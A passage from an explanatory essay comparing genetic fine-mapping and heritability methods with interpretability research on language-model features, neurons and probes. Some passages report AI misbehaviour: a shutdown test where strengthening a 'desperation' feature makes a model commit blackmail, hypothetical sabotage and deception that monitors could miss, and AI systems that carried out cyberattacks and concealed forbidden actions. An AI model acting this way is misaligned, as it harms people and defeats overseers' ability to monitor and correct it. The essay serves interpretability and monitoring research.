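where Φ gives the area under a bell curve to the left of a point. Many variants have more neighbors than this, and closer ones. If A had ten neighbors, all with a correlation of 0.99 with A and with each other, A would have the highest score only about 21% of the time.

The strongest hit can also be wrong when a region contains two causes. Suppose A and C both affect the trait, with expected z-scores of 7 and 5, and are uncorrelated with each other. B lies between them and has no effect, but its correlation is 0.7 with A and 0.5 with C. Because B reflects part of both effects, its expected score is 0.7 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.4, the highest of the three. A larger sample would not change the order, because it would multiply all three expected scores by the same factor.

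### From one top hit to a credible set

Fine-mapping replaces the single top hit with a probability for each variant. In the simplest version, exactly one variant in the region affects the trait, and each is equally likely to be that variant before anyone looks at the data. If the method also allows for a wide range of effect sizes, the probability that variant *j* is the cause is approximately

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j^2/2}}{\sum_k e^{z_k^2/2}}$$

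With z-scores of 6 and 5.7, A is *e*^1.755 or about 5.8 times as likely as B, so A has a probability of 85% and B has 15%. Geneticists then build a 95% credible set, the shortest list of variants with a combined probability of at least 95%, by adding variants, starting with the most probable, until they reach that total. Here the set contains both A and B, because A alone reaches only 85%.

A study would typically need about 1.7 times as many people to narrow the set to A alone. At a correlation of 0.99 it would need about 8 times as many, and at a correlation of 1 no sample would be large enough.

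Studying another population can be more useful than enlarging the sample. If A and B had a correlation of only 0.5 in another population, B's expected score there would be 3, and a study of the same size would leave almost no doubt about which one is causal. *Sequencing-based fine-mapping and in silico functional characterization of the 10q24.32 arsenic metabolism* used differences in correlation between populations to look for variants that affect how efficiently people process arsenic. It analyzed several exposed populations separately and then combined them, assuming that they have the same causal variants.

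The formula fails when a region has several causes, as in the example with A, B and C. In 2020, Gao Wang and colleagues introduced the "Sum of Single Effects" model, or SuSiE, which writes the full list of effects as a sum of simpler lists:

$$b = b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_K$$

Each *b*ₖ has exactly one nonzero entry, so it represents one cause. The algorithm first fits *b*₁ as if the region had a single cause, which gives each variant a probability of being that cause. It then subtracts *b*₁'s predictions from the trait values and fits *b*₂ to the remainder. After fitting the last component, it returns to the first, subtracts the other components' predictions from the original trait values, and fits it again. It keeps cycling through the components until the probabilities stop changing.

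SuSiE can correct a poor first choice because it revisits earlier components. In the example, *b*₁ starts on B, which has the highest score, and *b*₂ gradually converges on A. Subtracting A's effect reduces B's score from 7.4 to 7.4 − 0.7 × 7 = 2.5 but leaves C's score at 5, so *b*₁ moves to C. A simpler procedure that picked the top hit and never revisited it would have kept B.

Each component gets its own credible set. The number of components, *K*, must be large enough but need not be exact, because an extra component spreads its probability over many unrelated variants. Geneticists discard such sets by requiring a minimum "purity", the lowest correlation between any two variants in the set. For example, *Variant selection to maximize variance explained in cis-Mendelian randomization* used ten components and a minimum purity of 0.5.

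*Fine-mapping from summary data with the "Sum of Single Effects" model* (Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues, 2022) adapted SuSiE to work from z-scores and the correlations between variants, so geneticists can use it without individual DNA data. Its output still needs some checking. *Proteogenomic links to human metabolic diseases* found that SuSiE sometimes reported overlapping sets, and lowered the maximum number of components until the overlap disappeared.

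### Two features for green

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) described a similar problem in a language model. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what the model's neurons compute instead of rebuilding the activations at one layer. When the researchers asked the model for the color of grass in one word, two of the active features looked almost identical. They were in nearby layers, responded most strongly to green in computer code, and directly made words for green more likely. Inhibiting one of them, Feature B, changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other, Feature A, had no effect.

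The two features differ in which later features they influence. Feature A feeds into features for writing colors as hexadecimal codes, such as #6dbe5b. Feature B feeds into features for naming colors in various languages, including one that makes the model say "green". This suggested that A should matter when a prompt asks for a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

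To see whether this would work more generally, they collected 10 groups of three to five features that looked alike, where inhibiting only one feature in each group had an effect on a given prompt. They asked the model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. The score was

$$\text{normalized rank} = \frac{\text{predicted rank} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

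so 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus words it directly makes more likely | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, a score of 0.457 puts the right feature at an average position of 2.4, and 0.355 puts it at 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing. The usual descriptions were almost useless for this task, and the downstream connections helped only modestly. The sample was small, at ten groups. If the model ranked each group in much the same way every time, chance would typically shift the average score by about 0.12, so even the best score might be luck. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. The researchers chose groups in which similar features had different effects, so the test doesn't show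 how often descriptions mislead in general.

A more safety-relevant example involves several "desperation" features. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognizes this as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. Strengthening one of the features made it commit blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. That feature's connections suggested acting on desperation, but the others fed into features for discussing it. An engineer who relied on labels to choose which feature to monitor could easily have picked one that responds to the topic but doesn't influence the model's actions.

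When statistics can't narrow a credible set any further, geneticists also look at what each variant is connected to. The arsenic study checked whether the variants in its credible sets lay in stretches of DNA that regulate genes. This step is easier in a language model, because researchers can calculate the connections between features and inhibit each candidate directly.

The hex question also resembles a second population, because the two green features have different effects on it. But geneticists who combine populations assume that the causal variant is the same in all of them, whereas here the cause changed with the question. Pooling many kinds of prompts could therefore give both features a moderate probability and hide that each matters in different circumstances. Fine-mapping of features should be limited to one narrow behavior at a time.

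### When the dictionary decides what there is to find

A variant such as rs429358 is at the same place in the genome whether a DNA chip measures 500,000 variants or a million, but a larger SAE can replace old features with different ones.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones and checked whether the rebuilt activations became more accurate. Some features improved accuracy by adding information the smaller SAE had missed. Others mostly duplicated what was already there, sometimes as narrower versions of one feature and sometimes as combinations of several.

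SAEs learn features for combinations because this reduces the number of active features. A small SAE might have three features for colors and three for shapes, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, a feature for Einstein broke down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They doubt that any dictionary size gives the one correct list of features, and recommend trying several sizes for each task. *HiPACE* (2026) still calls it an open question whether a uniquely correct dictionary exists.

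*Feature splitting* occurs when a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, had one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Such a split is harmless if both features are easy to find. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that a "punctuation" feature may split into features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for the whole category, even if the category drives the model's behavior.

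Splitting can also make an association disappear. A broad feature might be active in 10% of transcripts and have a z-score of 8 for some behavior. If a larger dictionary splits it into ten features, each active in a different 1% of transcripts, each will have a z-score of about 2.4. The threshold for a dictionary of 32,768 features is about 4.8, so none of the ten would pass it on the same transcripts. SuSiE would not fix this, because it would treat the ten features as separate weak causes.

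*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S but didn't activate on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" activated instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. That effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from the "short" feature's direction.

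The penalty in the SAE's training explains why this happens. Suppose the two concepts have directions at right angles and equal strength. With separate features, each has a strength of 1 on the word "short", and the penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same activations with a strength of √2, about 1.41. The SAE therefore lowers the penalty by leaving "starts with S" inactive whenever "short" is active.

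Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they were active independently, but absorption appeared when one was active only together with another. They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on real models, including hundreds of public SAEs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives average absorption rates of up to about 35%, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. It also cautions that a proof for a simple case does not establish that the best possible SAE would absorb features.

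These experiments used spelling because the right answer is easy to check. If the same thing happens with deception, a general "deception" feature could be inactive in the transcripts where the model blackmails someone, because a blackmail feature is active instead. A regression would then underestimate the general feature's link with bad behavior, and a monitor that relied on the general feature would miss some of the worst cases.

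Smaller dictionaries avoid some of this but have the opposite problem, called hedging, in which an SAE with too few features merges correlated concepts into one feature. So no dictionary size avoids both problems.

Artificial data can show how many features an SAE misses, because the true features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features. Some of the known features were common and others very rare, as in real models. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) also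 reports that in 200 attempts, no SAE recovered the complete set of known features, even though the reconstructed activations were almost perfect.

These artificial features pointed in random directions, so the exact percentages may not apply to language models. But an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately without finding the right features. On real models, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random, frozen components did almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for precise edits to the model's knowledge, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the fully trained ones.

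A credible set is misleading when the causal variant is missing from the data. In the earlier example, variant A had an expected score of 6. If the chip doesn't measure A but does measure B and D, whose correlations with A are 0.95 and 0.8, their expected scores are 5.7 and 4.8. The formula divides 100% of the probability among the measured variants, so B gets 99% and becomes the only member of the 95% credible set, although it has no effect on the trait.

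Geneticists can largely fix this by sequencing the whole region, which reads almost every position. Researchers have no comparable way to complete an SAE's dictionary, but they can measure the SAE's error, the part of the activations that its features fail to reconstruct, and include it as an extra candidate. If removing the error changes the behavior as much as removing the best feature does, the cause may be missing from the dictionary.

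### Neurons as a fixed list

The list of a model's neurons is fixed and has no error term. This makes neurons attractive for fine-mapping if single neurons are meaningful enough to count as causes.

Cammarata's case begins with the early evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They took this as evidence that the network stored the car in a combination of neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no second published example. He thinks most neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs developed them gradually. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

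Several experiments support treating neurons as units:

- Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero at each step in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They could also predict from a short description whether a neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- Shone and Dunlap found that what a neuron adds to the residual stream keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. It usually took changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons had an understandable connection to the fact.
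- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for "are" over "is" almost perfectly while everything else stayed at its average value. SAE features did no better for the same number of units.

The last result contradicts a common belief, partly because earlier comparisons used the combined output of a layer's neurons instead of each neuron's own activity. Circuits built from the combined output needed about 100 times as many units.

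The strongest objection so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a forum post by the pseudonymous account inneratom-ai (2026). The figure of 92.2% comes from a single model, so the post repeats the measurement on 23 open models, counting the neurons each one needs per token to keep the rise in error at 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

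The original model is also a mixture of experts, which sends each token to only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Tigges and colleagues did not count one block that is always active. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted similar tokens into the same block.

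None of this refutes the claim that most neurons have one main function, and inneratom-ai has only announced a test of it. A model could use 286,000 neurons per token with each doing something simple. But knowing what each neuron does may still leave a very long list of possible causes. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

Two further doubts concern how widely the results apply. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the findings apply to their unpublished architectures, although Cammarata reports similar results in open models with trillions of parameters. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linsefors argues that models compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream rather than in the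 neurons. If so, a list of neurons would be a good basis for studying what each layer computes, but a concept in the residual stream might not match any single neuron.

Neurons can also split. Cammarata trained image models of different sizes and found that a small one might have a single neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. A search of the larger model's neurons would run into the same diluted associations as a search of a large dictionary. But a broad cause spread over many neurons is a fact about the model, because the split arose in training, while one spread over many SAE features may only result from the dictionary size a researcher chose.

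### What to borrow from fine-mapping

Interpretability researchers can adopt the credible set immediately. When several similar features are linked with a behavior, a study should report all the plausible ones, as geneticists do, instead of only the highest-scoring one. SuSiE needs only the z-scores and correlations, which are easy to calculate for features. Researchers can then inhibit each candidate on prompts where the candidates behave differently.

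The set's 95% probability of containing the cause does not carry over to SAE features, because it assumes that the cause is in the dictionary, and splitting and absorption give good reason to doubt that. Neurons come closer to meeting this assumption. For now, it would be sensible to run the same search on neurons and on SAEs of at least two sizes, and to put more trust in a cause that appears in all of them.

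## Many small effects: how widely traits and behaviors are spread

Fine-mapping looks for a few causes within one region of the genome at a time. But for most traits, geneticists found far more associated regions than they had expected. If model behaviors are similar, a search could return thousands of features that each have a small effect, and no short list of them would explain much of the behavior.

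### From 54 regions to 12,111 variants

Height is convenient for studying small effects because it is easy to measure and runs strongly in families. The first three GWAS of height covered more than 50,000 people and linked 54 regions of the genome to it. Together, these regions explained about 5% of the variation in height, which *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* calls very discouraging. In 2010 the GIANT consortium found 180 regions in more than 180,000 people, but these explained only about 10%, according to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*.

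In *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022) combined data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants with independent links to height. These variants explain about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, and much less in other populations. They lie in about 7,200 stretches of DNA that cover roughly a fifth of the genome. According to *Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases Among Six Mutually Exclusive Entities*, these variants account for nearly everything that common variants can explain in Europeans, so larger studies of Europeans should gain little from common variants.

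On average, each of the 12,111 variants explains 0.0033% of the variation in height. For a variant whose two versions are equally common, that is about half a millimeter per copy. Geneticists use the term polygenicity for a trait's dependence on very many variants, almost all with tiny effects.

### Missing heritability

The early results were discouraging because geneticists already had an estimate of how much there was to find. *Solving the missing heritability problem* (Young, 2019) defines heritability as the fraction of a trait's variation in a population that is due to genetic inheritance. Heritability describes differences between people, so a heritability of 80% for height doesn't mean that 80% of one person's height comes from their genes.

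The classic estimate comes from twins. Identical twins share all their DNA, while non-identical twins share half of the DNA that differs between people, on average. Suppose that genes account for a share *h²* of the variation and that the environment twins share accounts for *c²*. The correlations within pairs are then

$$r_{\text{identical}} = h^2 + c^2, \qquad r_{\text{non-identical}} = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + c^2$$

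Subtracting one from the other removes *c²*, which leaves

$$h^2 = 2 \times (r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{non-identical}})$$

With correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, heritability is 0.8, close to the usual twin estimate for height. The calculation assumes that identical twins don't grow up in more similar environments than non-identical twins. If they do, it counts some of the environment's influence as genetic.

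In 2010, family studies suggested that genes explained about 80% of the variation in height, while the known variants explained 10%. One possible reason for the gap was that most variants had effects too small to detect. Another was that DNA chips missed rare variants. Twin studies might also have overestimated heritability.

Geneticists can test the first explanation without knowing which variants matter. They check whether, among people who are not close relatives, pairs with slightly more similar DNA also have slightly more similar traits. This estimates how much all the measured variants explain together, including those that no study could detect individually.

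Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, did this with the full DNA sequences of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank. They included 40 million variants, some so rare that they make up only one in 10,000 copies, and studied 34 traits. For height, the gap has narrowed as follows:

| Source of the estimate | Share of variation in height |
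|---|---|
| 180 regions known in 2010 | 10% |
| 12,111 variants known in 2022 | 40% |
| All 40 million sequenced variants together | 71% |
| Comparison of relatives in the UK Biobank | 88% |

Across the 34 traits, the sequenced variants captured an average of 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives. Common variants contributed 68% and rare ones 20%. For 15 traits, the estimates from sequencing and from relatives did not differ significantly. The gap was largest for the length of telomeres (the caps at the ends of chromosomes), where the variants captured only about a third of the heritability estimated from relatives.

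Knowing that the variants matter together is much easier than identifying each one. A GWAS of the same 34 traits in 452,618 people found 12,129 associations. On average, these explained 31% of the heritability due to common variants and 11% of the heritability due to rare ones.

*The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* recounts how geneticists still disagree about what the sequencing study resolved. The disagreement depends largely on how far they trust the comparison with relatives. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* argues that such comparisons mix heritability with an unknown amount of environmental confounding. It points out that three methods, applied to different datasets, put heritability at about 30% on average, counting only additive genetic effects. On this view, some of the heritability that seemed to be missing never existed. Young warned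 in 2019 that more sequencing would not remove such methodological problems. Wainschtein and colleagues found that their estimates for education and intelligence were too high until they corrected for small geographical differences within the United Kingdom.

### How large a search has to be

A short derivation shows why height took millions of people. Suppose a variant explains a share *q* of a trait's variation. Its correlation with the trait is √*q*, so in a sample of *n* people its expected z-score is about √(*nq*). If this only just equals the threshold, random error will push the result below it half the time. For 80% power, the expected score has to exceed the threshold by 0.84, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. Therefore

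$$\sqrt{nq} = z_{\text{threshold}} + z_{\text{power}}, \qquad n \approx \frac{(z_{\text{threshold}} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{q}$$

At the GWAS threshold of 5×10⁻⁸, the numerator is (5.45 + 0.84)², or about 39.6. For an SAE with 32,768 features, the threshold of 1.5×10⁻⁶ gives (4.81 + 0.84)², or about 31.9.

| Share of variation explained | People needed in a GWAS | Independent prompts needed for 32,768 features |
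|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 3,200 |
| 0.1% | 40,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.01% | 400,000 | 320,000 |
| 0.001% | 4 million | 3.2 million |

*Human Complex Trait Genetics* reports that detecting a variant takes 7,900 people if it explains 0.5% of the variation in a trait and 460 if it explains 8%. The formula gives 7,920 and 495, but the 8% case should also be multiplied by 1 − *q*, which lowers 495 to 455. Detecting an average variant from the height study, which explains 0.0033%, takes about 1.2 million people.

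The number of prompts needed depends much more on the share of variation a feature explains than on the size of the dictionary. A feature that explains a tenth as much variation requires ten times as many prompts. Going from a dictionary of 32,768 features to one of 2.1 million requires only about 28% more.

A variant that explains a small share of a trait's variation can still have a large effect. The strongest association that Wainschtein and colleagues found involves a short deletion in the gene ASGR1. Each copy of the deletion raises the level of a liver enzyme by 1.43 standard deviations, which is very large for a single variant. But only 0.8% of copies of the gene in the population carry the deletion, so it explains about 3% of the variation in the enzyme's level. *Human Complex Trait Genetics* calls it a common misconception that rare variants with large effects are easier to find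 than common ones with small effects.

Features for sabotage or deception could have the same problem, and so could rare behaviors. Suppose a feature is active in a tenth of transcripts, and a model sabotages its task in two of 10,000 transcripts when the feature is active and one of 10,000 when it isn't. The feature explains only 0.0008% of the variation in sabotage. Finding it would take about 3.9 million transcripts, of which about 430 would contain sabotage. Researchers would do better to choose prompts on which sabotage is more common, though they might then be studying a different kind of sabotage from the one they care about.

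Samples of this size are feasible to collect for common behaviors. A recent search through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B used 10 million prompts to find groups of neurons and another 10 million to test them. Each prompt needed only one next-word prediction, which takes far less compute than generating a transcript of an agent at work.

### Core genes and peripheral genes

In *An Expanded View of Complex Traits* (2017), Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard tried to explain why so many genetic variants affect a single trait. They estimated that 62% of common variants were associated with height, including variants that have no effect themselves but are correlated with a nearby variant that does. It is hard to believe that so much of the genome has a specific role in growth.

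Their answer is the omnigenic model. A limited number of *core genes* affect a trait directly, for example by making a protein that bones need to grow. Cells regulate their genes through dense networks, in which changing the activity of one gene slightly changes the activity of many others. Almost any gene active in the relevant cells therefore has a small effect on the core genes. Boyle, Li and Pritchard call these other genes *peripheral* and propose that they account for most of the heritability because there are so many of them. If 20 core genes each explained 0.5% of a trait and 10,000 peripheral genes each explained 0.003%, the core genes would explain 10% and the peripheral genes 30%.

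In *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model* (2018), Naomi Wray and colleagues agreed that common diseases depend on very many variants, but doubted that each disease has a small set of core genes. They thought the search for core genes should not determine which experiments geneticists run. Two patients with the same diagnosis may have become ill through different combinations of genes, in which case no single set is central to the disease. Direct effects are also hard to define, because biologists can usually add further steps between a gene and a trait.

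The network part of the model applies to transformers almost by construction. Because all layers share the residual stream, any feature can influence any feature in a later layer. But the model also requires most features to have many influences large enough to matter, and whether they do has to be measured.

### A map of every feature in one layer

The closest thing to such a measurement comes from Geneformer, the model of gene activity in cells whose attention heads added nothing to simple statistics. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied the 4,065 features in layer 5 that were active often enough. He removed each in turn while the model processed 20 cells, and recorded which features changed in three later layers. He counted a connection if the change was larger than half a standard deviation and sufficiently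 consistent.

This produced 1,393,850 connections. The median feature had 284, and only eight had none. The three later layers contain up to 13,824 features, so removing an average feature noticeably changed about 2.5% of them. About half of the connections led to layer 6, which directly follows layer 5, and only 18% led to layer 17.

In Kendiukhov's counts, 72 features (1.8%) are hubs with more than 1,000 connections each. The 20 largest hubs have 32,044 connections in total and the other 52 have at most 1,327 each, so all 72 together have only 6–7% of the connections. That is about four times their proportional share, but ordinary features still have more than 90%. Kendiukhov emphasizes the hubs and suggests that much of the model's information has to pass through them, but his counts show a milder pattern.

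He also reports that 8 of the 20 largest hubs had no biological label, and warns that researchers who study only labeled features will miss important ones. They would miss these eight, but hubs were no less likely than other features to have a label, since 46% of all the features had none.

The total also depends heavily on the cutoff of half a standard deviation. Twenty cells is a small sample, and Kendiukhov did not compare the results with random changes of the same size. The map fits the omnigenic picture in that nearly every feature influences many others. It doesn't show how many features a particular behavior depends on, because a feature can change hundreds of later features without changing the model's output much.

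### Behaviors that depend on a few neurons

Several recent experiments count the neurons that a behavior needs, and some of the counts are very small. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B without deciding in advance which behaviors to look for. For each of 10 million prompts, they listed the neurons they estimated had the most influence on the model's prediction of the next word. They then grouped neurons into "communities" if they appeared together on these lists more often than their individual frequencies would predict.

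One community has six neurons, each in a different layer, and makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The researchers tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Removing the six neurons changed the probability of the model's preferred word, which averaged 0.57 beforehand, by an average of 0.42. Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

The researchers also tried the reverse, removing all 86,016 neurons in the six layers except those six neurons and four others that are important for almost any text. The probability of the preferred word then changed by only 0.08. The full community is also highly specific. It passed the researchers' tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of these ended in "an".

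Other communities are almost as small. Nine neurons determine whether the model writes "is" or "are" after "there", eight help with addition, and seven help copy a file name from earlier in the text. In one example, the prompt described malicious software disguised as "Delta.exe". Without the seven neurons, the model continued with a generic word instead of the file name.

Arora and colleagues found something similar for a task with an intermediate step. A model has to work out which state a city is in before it can name that state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented that intermediate step, and steering them changed the model's answer.

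Training can make a behavior more concentrated. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed models as they learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. After a model had mastered the task, the number of neurons needed to control agreement to the same degree kept falling. A network's design also matters. Cammarata could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Some ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99–100% of them interpretable, with the same size and training data.

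In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a small model built as a test bed completed sentences in the style of children's stories. For each of 16 prompts, the researchers looked for a small group of neurons that supported the model's chosen word. Groups of 20 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the word's probability for 14 of the 16 prompts. Removing the group reduced that probability at least fivefold for 11 prompts. For some of the rest, much of the probability remained because neurons outside the group supported the same word.

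These results show that some behaviors in language models are far more concentrated than height. One reason to expect this is that natural selection tends to remove variants that badly disrupt genes with many functions, which leaves geneticists with many weak variants. Training has no similar tendency to remove features with large effects, and it will strengthen a feature with broad influence if that improves the model's predictions.

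But the clearest examples all concern the next word, and most have a single right answer. Shilov and colleagues also tested their method on new prompts, counting only communities of up to 128 neurons. On 10.3% of these prompts, a community could explain what at least one of the model's 32 layers contributed. The figure fell to 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. A prompt counted as explained may therefore still have most of its layers unexplained. The researchers think some of the remaining predictions depend on many neurons and that their method missed some small groups.

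Deception in a long task involves thousands of word choices, so it may depend on many small effects, as height does, more than the choice of a word after "an" does. The persona features found in emergent misalignment are evidence against this, because steering just one of them could make an aligned model misaligned. But emergent misalignment comes from extra training on a narrow set of bad examples, which may concentrate the behavior in unusually few features.

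### When a probe needs more features

Sparse probing is another way to measure concentration. Researchers can limit a probe to the *k* most useful features and see how its accuracy changes as *k* grows. If a probe is as accurate with one feature as with a hundred, the information is concentrated.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this for 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, mainly using Google's Gemma-2-9B. The questions ranged from simple ones, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each question, they chose the *k* SAE features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts, and trained a probe on only those features.

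Accuracy rose with *k*, the number of features the probe used. The researchers used 16 features for interpretability and 128 for better performance, but an ordinary probe trained directly on the model's activations still did better on average. They also used a selection procedure to choose the best method for each question. It picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 questions, and overall accuracy was slightly lower than when SAE probes were not available.

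On average, SAE probes had no advantage when training examples were scarce, when one answer was rare, or when some labels were wrong. They often did worse on texts that differed from the training examples. To find out why, the researchers took three such questions, kept the top eight features for each, and asked another AI model to rank them by relevance. For the "living room" question, one feature responded to mentions of living rooms and another to objects in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved accuracy on this question and one other. For the third, which asked whether a historical figure was a politician, the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight.

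These results suggest that many properties of text involve more than a few features, but they don't show how many the model uses. If a larger dictionary has split a broad feature into ten narrow ones, a probe needs all ten to recover it. Some questions combine several simpler ones. A headline can reach the front page because it is about a war, an election or a famous person, and each of these may have its own concentrated feature. Extra features can also improve accuracy by correcting for noise in the first few. Finally, the results come from recognizing properties in text, which is a different task from producing a behavior.

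### Prediction without mechanism

When thousands of variants each contribute a little, geneticists can still make predictions by adding them up in a polygenic score. A linear probe does the same with activations:

$$\text{polygenic score} = \sum_j \text{effect}_j \times \text{copies}_j, \qquad \text{probe} = \sum_j \text{weight}_j \times \text{activation}_j$$

Height can be predicted from genetic variants without knowing how each variant affects growth, and a model's answer can be predicted from its activations without knowing how each activation affects the answer. A height score that explains 40% of the variation has a correlation of about 0.63 with actual height. If people typically differ from the average height for their sex by 6.5 cm, the score reduces the typical error to about 5 cm. That is useful for a group but imprecise for one person, and the score can be less accurate in a population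 with different ancestry.

Heritability sets an upper limit on how well a polygenic score can predict a trait. Interpretability researchers can measure a similar limit for probes that read a model's activations before it starts to answer. Two attempts at the same prompt start with identical activations, so they are like identical twins. Any difference between them comes from the random choice of words, which the probes can't predict.

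Suppose that half of the prompts lead to deception 30% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The average is 20%. The probability varies between prompts with a variance of 0.01, while the yes-or-no outcomes have a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Even a perfect probe could then explain only

$$\frac{0.01}{0.16} \approx 6\%$$

of the variation in single attempts. A probe that explains 5% would look poor, but it would have found most of what there is to find. If the researchers averaged 20 attempts at each prompt, the limit would rise to 57%, because much of the randomness would cancel. The correlation between two attempts gives the limit directly, without the assumption about equal environments that twin studies need.

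Anthropic's interpretability team has recently shifted its priorities toward work that doesn't require a full account of mechanisms. Lindsey writes in the December 2026 update that such an account has proven difficult. The team now focuses on monitoring misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior, along with basic research on how models think and generalize.

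Part of the reason is urgency. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was representing at the time, and they may not be able to learn this from its written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to Lindsey, tools that translate internal activity into text have made better progress, and Anthropic now uses them in its production monitors, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

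The change is weak evidence about how concentrated behaviors are, since most of these reasons would apply either way. Researchers at Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata and Shilov's co-authors work, drew a different conclusion that same autumn. Cammarata argues that researchers should study neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running large numbers of experiments. Anthropic also still studies mechanisms to some extent, because finding the cause of a particular incident requires some of the same work on a smaller scale.

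### Why the top-ranked gene may not be the most specific

When a search finds thousands of associations, researchers also have to rank them, and the ranking can mislead. Jeffrey Spence, Hakhamanesh Mostafavi and colleagues (2025) compared GWAS with burden tests across 209 traits and found that the two methods pointed to different genes. A burden test counts rare variants that alter a gene's protein and checks whether people who carry them differ in the trait.

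NYU Langone Health's *Study Clarifies How Genetic Findings Should Be Used to Understand Disease* distinguishes two properties of a gene. *Importance* is how much disrupting the gene changes the trait. *Specificity* is how far the gene's effects are limited to that trait. Burden tests mostly find specific genes, because natural selection makes damaging variants very rare in genes with many functions. GWAS finds specific genes too, but also genes that influence many traits, because variants in regulatory DNA often change a gene's activity only slightly and can remain common. In both methods, the p-value was a poor guide to importance.

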